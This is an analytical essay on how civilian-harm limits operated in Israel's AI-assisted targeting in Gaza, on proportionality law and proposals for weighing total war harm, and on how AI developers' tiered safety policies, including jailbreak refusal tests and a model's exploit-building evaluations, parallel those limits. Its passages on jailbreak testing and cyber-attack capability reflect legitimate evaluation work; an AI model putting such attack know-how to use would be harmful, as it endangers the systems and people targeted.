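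Actual deaths were far below that ceiling. +972 put the Palestinian toll at 11,078 by 11 November, or a little over 300 a day, fighters included. The IDF had struck about 15,000 targets by then, so on average fewer than one person died per target. A minority of strikes were much deadlier. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths.

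On these figures, a limit of 500 a day might have stopped strikes on the worst days but not on an average one. The comparison is rough, because the toll excludes bodies under the rubble and the order covered all civilians put in danger, some of whom would survive. Still, an aggregate limit has no effect if commanders set it above the harm they would cause without it.

The IDF later tightened some of the rules. From November 2023, officers could endanger only half as many civilians as before when attacking low-level fighters, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. To attack some senior Hamas leaders, though, commanders approved strikes that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians.

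In a 700-word reply to the Times, the IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It called the conflict unprecedented and said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, told the Times that military leaders had believed Israel faced an existential threat. The IDF and its critics therefore agree that the rules changed, but the IDF did not confirm the figure of 20 in its reply as reported.

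### What six intelligence officers described

Eight months before the Times investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) had reported similar limits. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. One said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. An officer said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade.

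An officer whom +972 calls B. described several changes in the first weeks. At first, he said, officers "didn't really count people" in each house because they couldn't tell who was at home. By his account, the limit for a junior militant was then 15, dropped to five after a week, and later rose again. The Times had military records as well as interviews, so the figure of 20 has better support than these changes, which depend on one man's memory.

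The IDF disputed most of this in a statement to the Guardian, which had covered the same testimony. The IDF said that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually rather than "categorically". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant.

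That last denial is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said publicly. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

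### How the software works and what people checked

Israeli analysts used at least three systems. One, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings, tunnels and other sites. According to The Washington Post, it draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. Image recognition can find traces of a buried rocket launcher in 30 minutes, a task that used to take analysts a week. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of places ready for attack.

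Engineers train Lavender on data about known militants, and it rates the rest of the population by looking for similar patterns. Human Rights Watch says the method is probably "positive unlabeled learning", in which the algorithm has confirmed examples of militants but none of civilians. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses, which is also common among civilians in a war. +972's sources said that nearly everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100, and that officers chose the score above which a person became a target. A third system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of people on the target list and alerted officers when those people came home.

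The number of targets depended heavily on the cut-off score officers chose. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. Before the army approved automatic use of the list, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people wrongly identified. The error rate was probably higher after officers lowered the cut-off, because this added people with weaker evidence against them.

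Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. Two people told The Washington Post that the army cut the requirement for Lavender's predictions from two pieces of human intelligence to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration. B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just to make sure the target was a man. The Post reports review times from three minutes to five hours.

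These accounts may describe different units or different weeks. The Post's reporting gives +972's some support, although both relied heavily on anonymous sources and may have shared some of them. The IDF says that an officer must approve every recommendation and that analysts examine each target independently. The approval requirement is compatible with B.'s account, since an officer can approve a target after a 20-second check. The claim about independent examination conflicts with that account unless someone else had already examined the target.

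The number of deaths attributable to Lavender is also unclear. +972's sources said that the army approved automatic use of its lists about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that commanders then stopped it to save bombs. If both accounts are right, the mass bombing hardly overlapped with the automatic use of the lists. Another officer contradicted E., saying that the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands only when ground troops entered Gaza.

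### How faster target production multiplies a per-strike limit

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The same limit of 20 expected civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 1,000 expected deaths a year at the first rate and up to 2,000 a day at the second.

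The IDF's published totals, which +972 compiled, show how much faster it struck in 2023.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| First 35 days of 2023 war | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Better software cannot explain the whole increase. In 2021 the army was already using AI to find targets, yet it struck fewer per day than in 2008–09 or 2012, and intelligence sources said it still ran short of targets worth hitting. In 2023 the pace was highest in the first five days, when officers could still draw on a target bank built up over years. About half of the targets in those days were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army bombs these mainly to make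 civilians put pressure on Hamas. Commanders had decided to bomb more kinds of target, which they could do without an algorithm.

AI probably did more to sustain the pace than to start it. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the target bank ran low and that the Gospel refilled it, which let the bombing continue without a break. By mid-December the IDF had struck more than 22,000 targets, including 3,500 since a truce ended on 1 December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The post-truce strikes hit roughly 250 targets a day, still well above the average of any earlier campaign.

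The IDF told the Post that its AI tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate. That could be true of each strike even if the tools increased total deaths. +972 reports that 606 people died in bombed homes in the 2014 war, about a quarter of the civilian deaths. That implies roughly 2,400 civilian deaths, or about 0.4 per target. In the first five weeks of the 2023 war, about 0.7 people died per target, fighters included. The number of targets per day rose about fourfold between the two wars, while deaths per target less than doubled. The comparison is rough because both tolls include people killed by artillery and in ground fighting, but the increase in deaths appears to come more from the number of strikes than from deaths per strike.

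Supporters of the technology also argue that finding targets faster saves lives by shortening a war. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made this argument to the Post when the war in Gaza was already in its fifteenth month.

### Four causes of higher civilian deaths

A higher limit, more targets, the choice of bombs and mistakes about who was present could each have raised the number of civilian deaths. Only an increase in targets under an unchanged limit is clearly a case of a fixed limit restraining less, though critics often combine all four into a single charge against AI.

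B.'s account suggests that the old limit of five would still have restrained officers, even with Lavender supplying the names. When the limit fell to five, he said, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Another officer gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. A limit of 15 or 20 would allow a strike on that house, but a limit of five would not. Many potential strikes seem to have fallen between these limits, so changing the limit had a large effect. Software could propose thousands of such houses, but officers could bomb them only because commanders had raised the limit from five to 20.

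More targets can weaken a fixed limit, because total harm grows with the number of strikes even when every strike complies. In Gaza, part of the growth in targets came from policy. The army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, an attack it had previously reserved for senior commanders, and officers lowered the score that put a person on the list. A fixed limit lost force only through the additional targets that analysts found because the software was faster, and nobody has published the figures needed to separate those from the targets added by policy.

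The effects of a higher limit and more targets also multiply, so if the limit rises fourfold and the number of strikes threefold, the rules permit twelve times as many deaths. Under the old limit, officers could not have attacked many of the targets that the faster software produced. Officers might have run out of targets without the software, as Arab News, citing the defence analyst Noah Sylvia, reports they did in 2014 and 2021.

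In the American cases, more precise weapons brought new targets within the limit, but in Gaza, three officers told +972, the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive ones. Such a bomb could destroy a whole house, which increased the expected deaths, and a limit of 20 allowed for that. The limit still had some effect. One source said the army would not strike a junior militant who lived in a high-rise, because keeping the harm down there would have required a costlier bomb. Cheap bombs can raise total deaths under a fixed limit, but the increase comes from a decision to use more of what the limit allows, not from better technology.

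Sources disagree on how many of the bombs were unguided. Lawfare reports that Israel dropped more than 29,000 bombs in the first six weeks and that nearly half were unguided, close to the 45% that CNN attributed to American intelligence. The IDF says that the "clear majority" of its munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers make unguided bombs accurate as well. The American estimate implies that 55% were guided, a smaller majority than the IDF's description suggests.

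Israeli commanders had once chosen smaller bombs to spare civilians. In 2002 a one-ton bomb killed the Hamas military leader Salah Shehade, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, and caused an outcry in Israel. The next year, when senior Hamas figures met in a building, the air force used only a quarter-ton bomb for fear of killing everyone else inside, and the leaders escaped.

Errors in counting civilians are harder to classify. A limit applies to the estimate, so if the estimate is too low, officers can comply and still kill more people than the limit allows. According to Israel Hayom's summary of the Times investigation, the army replaced detailed surveillance with statistical models based on phone use. Human Rights Watch describes a related system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to see how many residents had left. The army apparently posted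 data online by mistake, which included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where officers relied on the system to plan strikes.

Such a method could give a badly wrong estimate for a single building. Suppose 60 people lived in a building before the war and the phone data suggest that three-quarters of the block has left. The estimate is then 15 people, and a limit of 20 would allow the strike. But if the families in that building stayed and took in relatives, more than 60 people may be inside. Phone data are unreliable after a power cut, when many phones have run out of charge.

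Even if a method's estimates are right on average, it will underestimate the deaths from the strikes that a fixed limit allows. Suppose 100 buildings each hold 30 civilians, and analysts estimate 15 deaths for half of the buildings and 45 for the other half. The average estimate is correct, but a limit of 20 allows only the strikes with underestimates. Officers then approve 50 strikes with an expected total of 750 deaths, and if everyone inside is killed, 1,500 people die. Producing targets faster increases the number of these errors in proportion.

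This is a failure of measurement, and it can happen whether or not the technology improves. Automation contributes to it when a quick estimate replaces a slow one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also notes that nobody outside the IDF can fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems.

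Uncertainty about the target's own position can also increase the harm. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later +972 Magazine investigation, draws on conversations with 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service. They said that when the army did not know exactly where a Hamas commander was hiding underground, it bombed the residential area above, and that it authorised hundreds of civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. In those attacks, the army made up for poor intelligence with more bombs and a higher limit on civilian deaths.

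## Judging civilian harm attack by attack or over a whole war

American and Israeli commanders set limits on expected deaths per strike as a matter of policy, since the law of war contains no such number. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target if the expected incidental harm to civilians or their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". States first wrote this rule into a treaty in 1977, as Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, but lawyers generally agree that the rule is also customary law, which binds states that never joined, and that it applies in civil wars too.

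*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) explains that the comparison counts civilian harm more broadly than military advantage. Civilian harm counts if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it, even if the attack causes it indirectly. For example, if bombing a power station will shut down a water purification plant and people will die of disease as a result, the attacker must include those deaths in the estimate. The advantage must be military, so political gains and damage to civilian morale don't count. The attacker must also discount the advantage by the chance that it never materialises.

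Nobody has found a common unit for measuring civilian harm and military advantage. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, could give only easy cases. An air force may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In cases between these, the committee expected a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander to disagree, and it proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

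### What counts as one attack

Commanders weigh each attack separately, so their judgment depends a good deal on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines an attack as any act of violence against an opponent, offensive or defensive, which could describe a single shot. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge military advantage from "the attack considered as a whole and not only from isolated parts thereof". The United States and Israel have made similar statements.

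The declarations address a real difficulty, which is that the value of one attack can depend on other operations. In 1944 the Allies bombed the Pas de Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy. Judged alone, those raids achieved little, and their value is clear only when the landing is included. Under Gillard's test, the whole operation counts as the attack if the advantage from one act depends on others; otherwise, each act is judged separately.

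But the declarations mention only the advantage, and an attacker could exploit that. Suppose an air force must destroy four radar sites to open a safe route for its aircraft, and expects each strike to kill five civilians. A commander who weighs the value of the whole route against five deaths for each strike will find every strike easy to justify. The value of the route should be weighed against all 20 deaths. Gillard insists that the attacker must count harm over the same span as the advantage, or the weighing serves no purpose.

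Even on this broader reading, the largest possible "attack" is an operation. No state in her account treats a whole war as one.

### Why the total can escape both bodies of law

Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, argue that judging each attack separately leaves a gap, because every attack in a war may be proportionate while total civilian deaths reach a level nobody would have accepted at the outset. They cite Israel's position on its past operations in Gaza, which is that the law does not require it to assess total casualties if it can justify those in every operation.

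The separate law on when states may resort to force has its own proportionality requirement, but Lubell and Cohen think it gives little help. Many lawyers apply it only to the initial decision to use force, before anyone knows how the war will go, and it was designed for wars between states. Lawyers also tend to ask whether a state used more force than it needed, which is a test of necessity rather than proportion. Lubell and Cohen illustrate the difference with a police officer who can stop a fleeing traffic offender only by shooting him. The shot would be necessary to stop him but grossly disproportionate.

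Critics made similar complaints after the 1991 Gulf War. They accepted that the coalition had aimed at legitimate military targets but said the campaign as a whole had done excessive long-term damage to Iraq's economy and so to its civilians. The British scholar Françoise Hampson suggested that if the evidence supported this, the definition of a military target might need to take into account the likely cumulative effect on civilians of attacking that kind of target.

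A series of attacks can do more harm than its military advantage justifies even if each attack was justified on its own, because advantages and harms often don't simply add up. Gillard finds it counter-intuitive that attacks which are lawful one by one could become unlawful when added together. But an army may capture the same hill three times, or kill a commander whose deputy replaces him by the evening. The existing rule accounts for some of this, since an officer who has seen the enemy recover twice should expect less from a third attack. Harm can also compound. Losing the last of five hospitals is far worse than losing the first, and mental illness often results from long exposure to war, so it may not appear in the estimate for any single strike. *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law* (Diamond and van Benthem, 2026) cites World Health Organization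 figures that about one person in five who has lived through war in the previous ten years has a condition such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to consider whether the war's aim justifies the harm the war causes. An army could apply the rule scrupulously to every attack in a war fought for a trivial aim.

### The Kupreškić judgment and the NATO bombing

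In January 2000, an ICTY trial chamber under Judge Antonio Cassese suggested in *Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreškić* that total civilian harm might matter. The case concerned an attack by Bosnian Croat forces on the village of Ahmići in April 1993. The charges described gunmen killing Muslim families in and around their homes, so the case did not depend on incidental harm from attacks on military targets.

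The judges started from the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that refers to the principles of humanity and the public conscience. They held that courts should use those principles to interpret a rule of war that is too loose. Their example, which the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) reprints in its casebook, was repeated attacks that each fall in a "grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness". They wrote that the cumulative effect of such attacks might justify concluding that the attacks were contrary to international law.

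The judges' reasoning is narrower than people sometimes make it. They were describing attacks of doubtful legality and had in mind the articles on precautions, not Article 51(5)(b). Their reasoning does not imply that a long enough series of clearly lawful attacks becomes unlawful.

The tribunal's prosecutor soon had to consider the Kupreškić passage, because people had asked her office to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. In 2000 her advisory committee called the passage a "progressive statement" of the law whose application was far from clear, and concluded that merely adding up lawful attacks cannot turn them into a crime. That conclusion concerned only criminal liability, and a state can break the law of war without any individual having committed a crime. The committee took the judges to mean that all the civilian victims should be weighed together against what the campaign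 was meant to achieve. Lubell and Cohen proposed nearly the same thing twenty years later.

But the committee's general assessment did not do that weighing. The committee noted that NATO had flown 10,484 strike sorties, released 23,614 munitions and killed about 500 civilians, and found that these figures did not suggest a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. That is about one death for every 21 strike sorties or 47 munitions. This rate is low, but it would have been the same if NATO had flown twice as many sorties, released twice as many munitions and killed 1,000 civilians.

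Few have followed the judges' suggestion. Gillard finds little if any support for it, and thinks that repeated high civilian harm should instead prompt questions about whether the attacker took proper precautions. Some lawyers still want total harm to count under the law. Diamond and van Benthem cite a 2025 paper by Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, who argues that the law must account for the harm that builds up over a conflict, though he concedes that the opposite reading is defensible.

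### The proposal for strategic proportionality

Lubell and Cohen want to keep the existing test and add a second, which would require that the overall harm expected from a war not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims.

| | Proportionality rule | Strategic proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Foreseeable civilian harm from one attack | Harm from the whole war, including mental illness, ruined infrastructure and effects on neighbouring countries |
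| Weighed against | The concrete and direct military advantage from that attack | The strategic aims of the war |
| Who decides | Whoever plans or orders the attack | The high command and political leaders |
| When | Before and during the attack | At the start, at major changes of weapons or targeting policy, and throughout the war |
| Status | Binding law | Proposed law |

Lubell and Cohen's test would apply to both states and armed groups, including in civil wars. It would not excuse an attack that fails the ordinary rule, however important the war. They mention "target banks" and general targeting policies as occasions for a fresh assessment, so Israel's October 2023 decisions to raise its strike limit and attack more kinds of target would have required one.

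Lubell and Cohen describe strategic proportionality as *lex ferenda*, meaning law as it ought to be, and look for signs that states already act on it. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 and Israel left Lebanon in 2000, in both cases without winning and partly because of the human toll. These withdrawals are fairly weak evidence, because both countries were also losing soldiers, and a government can abandon a war over its losses without accepting that the law required it to. Lubell and Cohen have stronger evidence in official statements that condemn a use of force as "disproportionate" when neither existing test clearly explains the word.

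A research project called Cumulative Civilian Harm has worked on the idea since 2023. The University of Oxford says the project has £1.5 million in funding and is led by Essex, with Oxford, Georgetown, Duke and the Israel Democracy Institute as partners. According to the American grant summary, which TREA reposts, the project will review law and military manuals, interview senior decision-makers, run survey experiments in conflict zones, and develop a legal and policy framework. The summary also adds to the 2020 proposal the condition that belligerents would have to weigh the harm against "clearly defined" objectives. This condition is useful because nobody can weigh harm against objectives that a government has never stated.

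In 2026, Georgetown Law still described the framework and a planned public database of state practice as under development, and was asking for more money. It had published an account of an October 2025 workshop and was interviewing current and former leaders in the United States, Britain and Israel about whether they consider cumulative harm. The 2020 article, which predates the project, explains how the test would work in more detail than the project's pages do.

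### Objections to counting the whole war

Commanders cannot know in advance how much civilian harm a whole war will cause. Wars are unpredictable, and even an estimate for an attack on one building can be badly wrong. Lubell and Cohen reply that leaders would revise their forecast as the war went on, at meetings they already hold. In 1999, for instance, NATO governments debated whether to step up the bombing of Yugoslavia given the civilian deaths that would probably follow.

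Revising the forecast raises the harder question of whether to count deaths that have already happened. Suppose a government decides that its aim would justify at most 10,000 civilian deaths, and expects 6,000. After a year 9,000 civilians have died, and the generals expect another 3,000 deaths before they win. If past deaths count, the total will be 12,000 and the government must stop, even though it is close to success. If only future deaths count, it weighs 3,000 deaths against the entire aim and continues. It can reason the same way every year, however many people have already died. Lubell and Cohen refer to "overall harm", which suggests that past deaths count. A test that ignored past deaths would work much like a per-decision limit, with each year of war as a separate decision.

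A limit on total civilian harm could also fall on whichever unit attacks last. If earlier units have used up nearly all of the limit on careless strikes, a later unit may have to forgo a well-planned strike on a far more important target. A court seeking to punish someone would also have trouble deciding which attack in the series was unlawful. Lubell and Cohen avoid both problems by placing the duty on the high command and its political superiors, while field officers keep applying the ordinary rule to each attack. That seems right, but leaders who conclude that a war is killing too many people still have to turn that conclusion into orders, such as lowering the limit on civilian harm per strike or removing some kinds of target from the list. Soldiers in the field would mostly experience strategic proportionality as a stricter limit on each decision.

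The worry that a permitted total becomes an allowance predates the proposal. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, several opposed any proportionality rule because they thought it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. They accepted it once the negotiators had tied it to a duty to take precautions, as Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*. The same duty can address the worry about a whole war, because an army well below any acceptable total must still reduce the harm from its next strike as far as it feasibly can.

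That answer works better in theory than in practice. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2025) holds that commanders must exhaust precautions before and while weighing harm against advantage. Dorsey also warns that relying too heavily on computer models in targeting may make civilian harm seem normal. A published figure for a whole war could easily have the same effect. Lubell and Cohen propose no figure, which makes the test harder to treat as a budget for civilian harm but also harder to enforce.

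Without a figure, the result depends on how highly a government values its own aims, and a government that believes it is fighting for survival can justify almost any total. Lubell and Cohen admit that the test is subjective, but point out that the existing rule is too and is still useful against extreme cases. The broad aims of the war may also influence judgments about single attacks, where the law excludes them. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* describes frequent, similar missteps when lawyers carry proportionality from one body of law into another. Lubell and Cohen insist on keeping the tests separate, but the officers who judge single attacks will often work for the people who judge the whole war.

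### Precautions that become stricter as weapons improve

Diamond and van Benthem think that existing law already covers part of the gap. Article 57(1) of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which include troop movements and evacuation orders as well as attacks. They argue that taking constant care requires keeping track of the harm already done. They concede that the duty leaves armies wide discretion over what is reasonable, which may limit its effect. The duty also sets no upper limit on total harm, so a belligerent that did everything reasonable to reduce harm would have complied however many people had died.

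Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. This more specific duty persuaded states to accept the proportionality rule. "Feasible" means practicably possible in the circumstances at the time, so the duty demands more of an army with better equipment. Suppose an officer expects that striking a target with one bomb would kill four civilians and that using a different bomb would kill one, and the target is important enough to justify either result. The proportionality rule allows both, but the duty to take precautions rules out the first bomb if the second is available and would work.

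This duty therefore becomes stricter as technology improves, but it doesn't limit the number of attacks. An army can take every feasible precaution in each attack and still kill more people in total if it attacks more often.

Armies can also use better technology to protect their own forces rather than civilians. For part of the 1999 campaign, NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, too high to check some targets by eye. The prosecutor's committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in this. Keeping the pilots out of danger was easier to defend because the committee believed that modern technology had allowed crews to tell military targets from civilian ones in the vast majority of cases.

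An accurate bomb is not a sufficient precaution either. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train moved onto the bridge just before impact, too late for the operator to divert the bomb. The bridge was still standing, so the operator aimed a second bomb at its far end, but the train had slid forward and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. Waiting before dropping the second bomb might have helped, whereas greater accuracy would not have.

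Lawyers disagree about whether a well-equipped army has to use its most precise weapons. Those who think it does can cite the words "all feasible" and the requirement to minimise harm, since the army could use the guided bombs it has in storage. Sari goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* (2025). He suggests one could persuasively argue that passing over a feasible, less harmful weapon makes an attack indiscriminate, which would put it in the same legal category as an attack that causes excessive civilian harm.

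Markham and Schmitt, by contrast, allow an attacker to hold back guided bombs for a good military reason. This can even save civilians, because an air force that uses its last guided bomb on a truck in open country won't have it the next week for a target beside a hospital.

It is harder to decide whether expense can make a precaution unfeasible. The Israeli officers who described using unguided bombs on junior militants gave cost as the reason. If that excuse is valid, even a rich army can use it whenever a target seems unimportant. But if armies could never consider cost, they might have to use their most expensive weapons wherever doing so would save a single window. The duty to take precautions also depends on what an army has, so buying precise weapons brings stricter obligations. An army that keeps its old weapons can still lawfully use them in places where a better-equipped opponent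 could not.

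## Capability tiers in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers design their safety policies to require stronger safeguards as models become more capable, much as armies must take greater precautions as their weapons improve. A company must have these safeguards in place before it releases a model or, in some cases, continues training it. But the last step in such a policy is to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the limit on acceptable risk stays the same while safeguards improve, the company can release more dangerous models to more people without breaking its own rules.

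### From a capability test to a release decision

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic scheme, in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

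OpenAI, for example, first applied the Critical tier of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in 2026. The process starts from a capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

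The company then tests the model. Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release that summer, scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can write attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it attacked a hardened web browser and built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

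A model's capability tier determines which safeguards the company needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The company then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards mostly left out how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework defines its capability thresholds fairly precisely but is vague about how much risk may remain when a model is released.

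### How better safeguards widen what a company can release

OpenAI's figures for Astra can illustrate the effect of pairing a stronger model with stronger safeguards. The company tested Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Sol refused 59% of these requests for help with cyberattacks and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. If a company set a limit on expected harm per attempt that Sol met, Astra would also meet it even if each successful attempt could do almost five times as much harm.

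Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse the model, and each success with Sol does 1 unit of harm. Sol then does 410 units of harm a month. If each success with Astra does 4 units, its 85 successes do 340, so Astra passes a limit on harm per attempt that Sol only just met. But if Astra also attracts three times as many users, and misuse attempts triple too, it does 1,020 units. Nobody has measured these harms, and real attackers also face other defences, such as software that monitors conversations. Still, a model can pass a test of harm per attempt while doing more harm in total.

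Safeguards reduce the danger from AI models, much as accuracy reduced the danger of bombing to bystanders. Unlike greater accuracy, however, greater capability increases the danger until safeguards catch up. Total harm depends on whether capability or safeguards improve faster, as well as on exposure.

OpenAI restricted access where the danger was greatest. It planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more people who defend computer systems. It also accepted a safety margin. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI called this more friction than it ultimately wanted and intended to reduce it by adjusting the safeguards. That would benefit users, but it would also remove a margin,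 much as more exact estimates do, because a crude filter stops some harmful requests that a finer one would wrongly allow.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. Anthropic (2026) lists the later versions and the reasons for them.

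| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First safety levels, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard |
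| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; research thresholds merged; Risk Reports introduced |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Company's trustees may request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.3 may not be the latest. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted nine versions of Anthropic's policy by September, one more than the company had listed after the May update.

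Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that language in version 3.0. In version 3.1, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the main reason Anthropic gave for changing its commitments was a collective-action problem. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic alone slowed down to build safeguards, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic believes it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore keeps some of its old commitments whatever its competitors do, including its current protections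 against chemical and biological weapons. It has turned others into recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. Koessler and colleagues had warned of much the same problem with risk thresholds, which reward low estimates of risk.

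The collective-action argument is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause would greatly reduce the total risk. But every developer can make the same argument. If three companies each reason that the other two will go ahead, all three will, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. Only an agreement or a law can solve that problem, so Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

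### GovAI's criticisms and reasons for approval

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, largely because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and might have led regulators to step in. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high but justifies the release, it will not get the same reaction.

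Williams and Freund were less worried about the change to Anthropic's policy than some other critics, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also had an exception letting the company weaken its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Many people had still understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so it lost some trust when it changed the policy. Williams and Freund also feared that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would now weaken their own without adding anything in return.

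They suggested inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

On balance they came to approve. They compared three options for a company that could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, but it would then have a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the last option because it was honest. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and had promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar.

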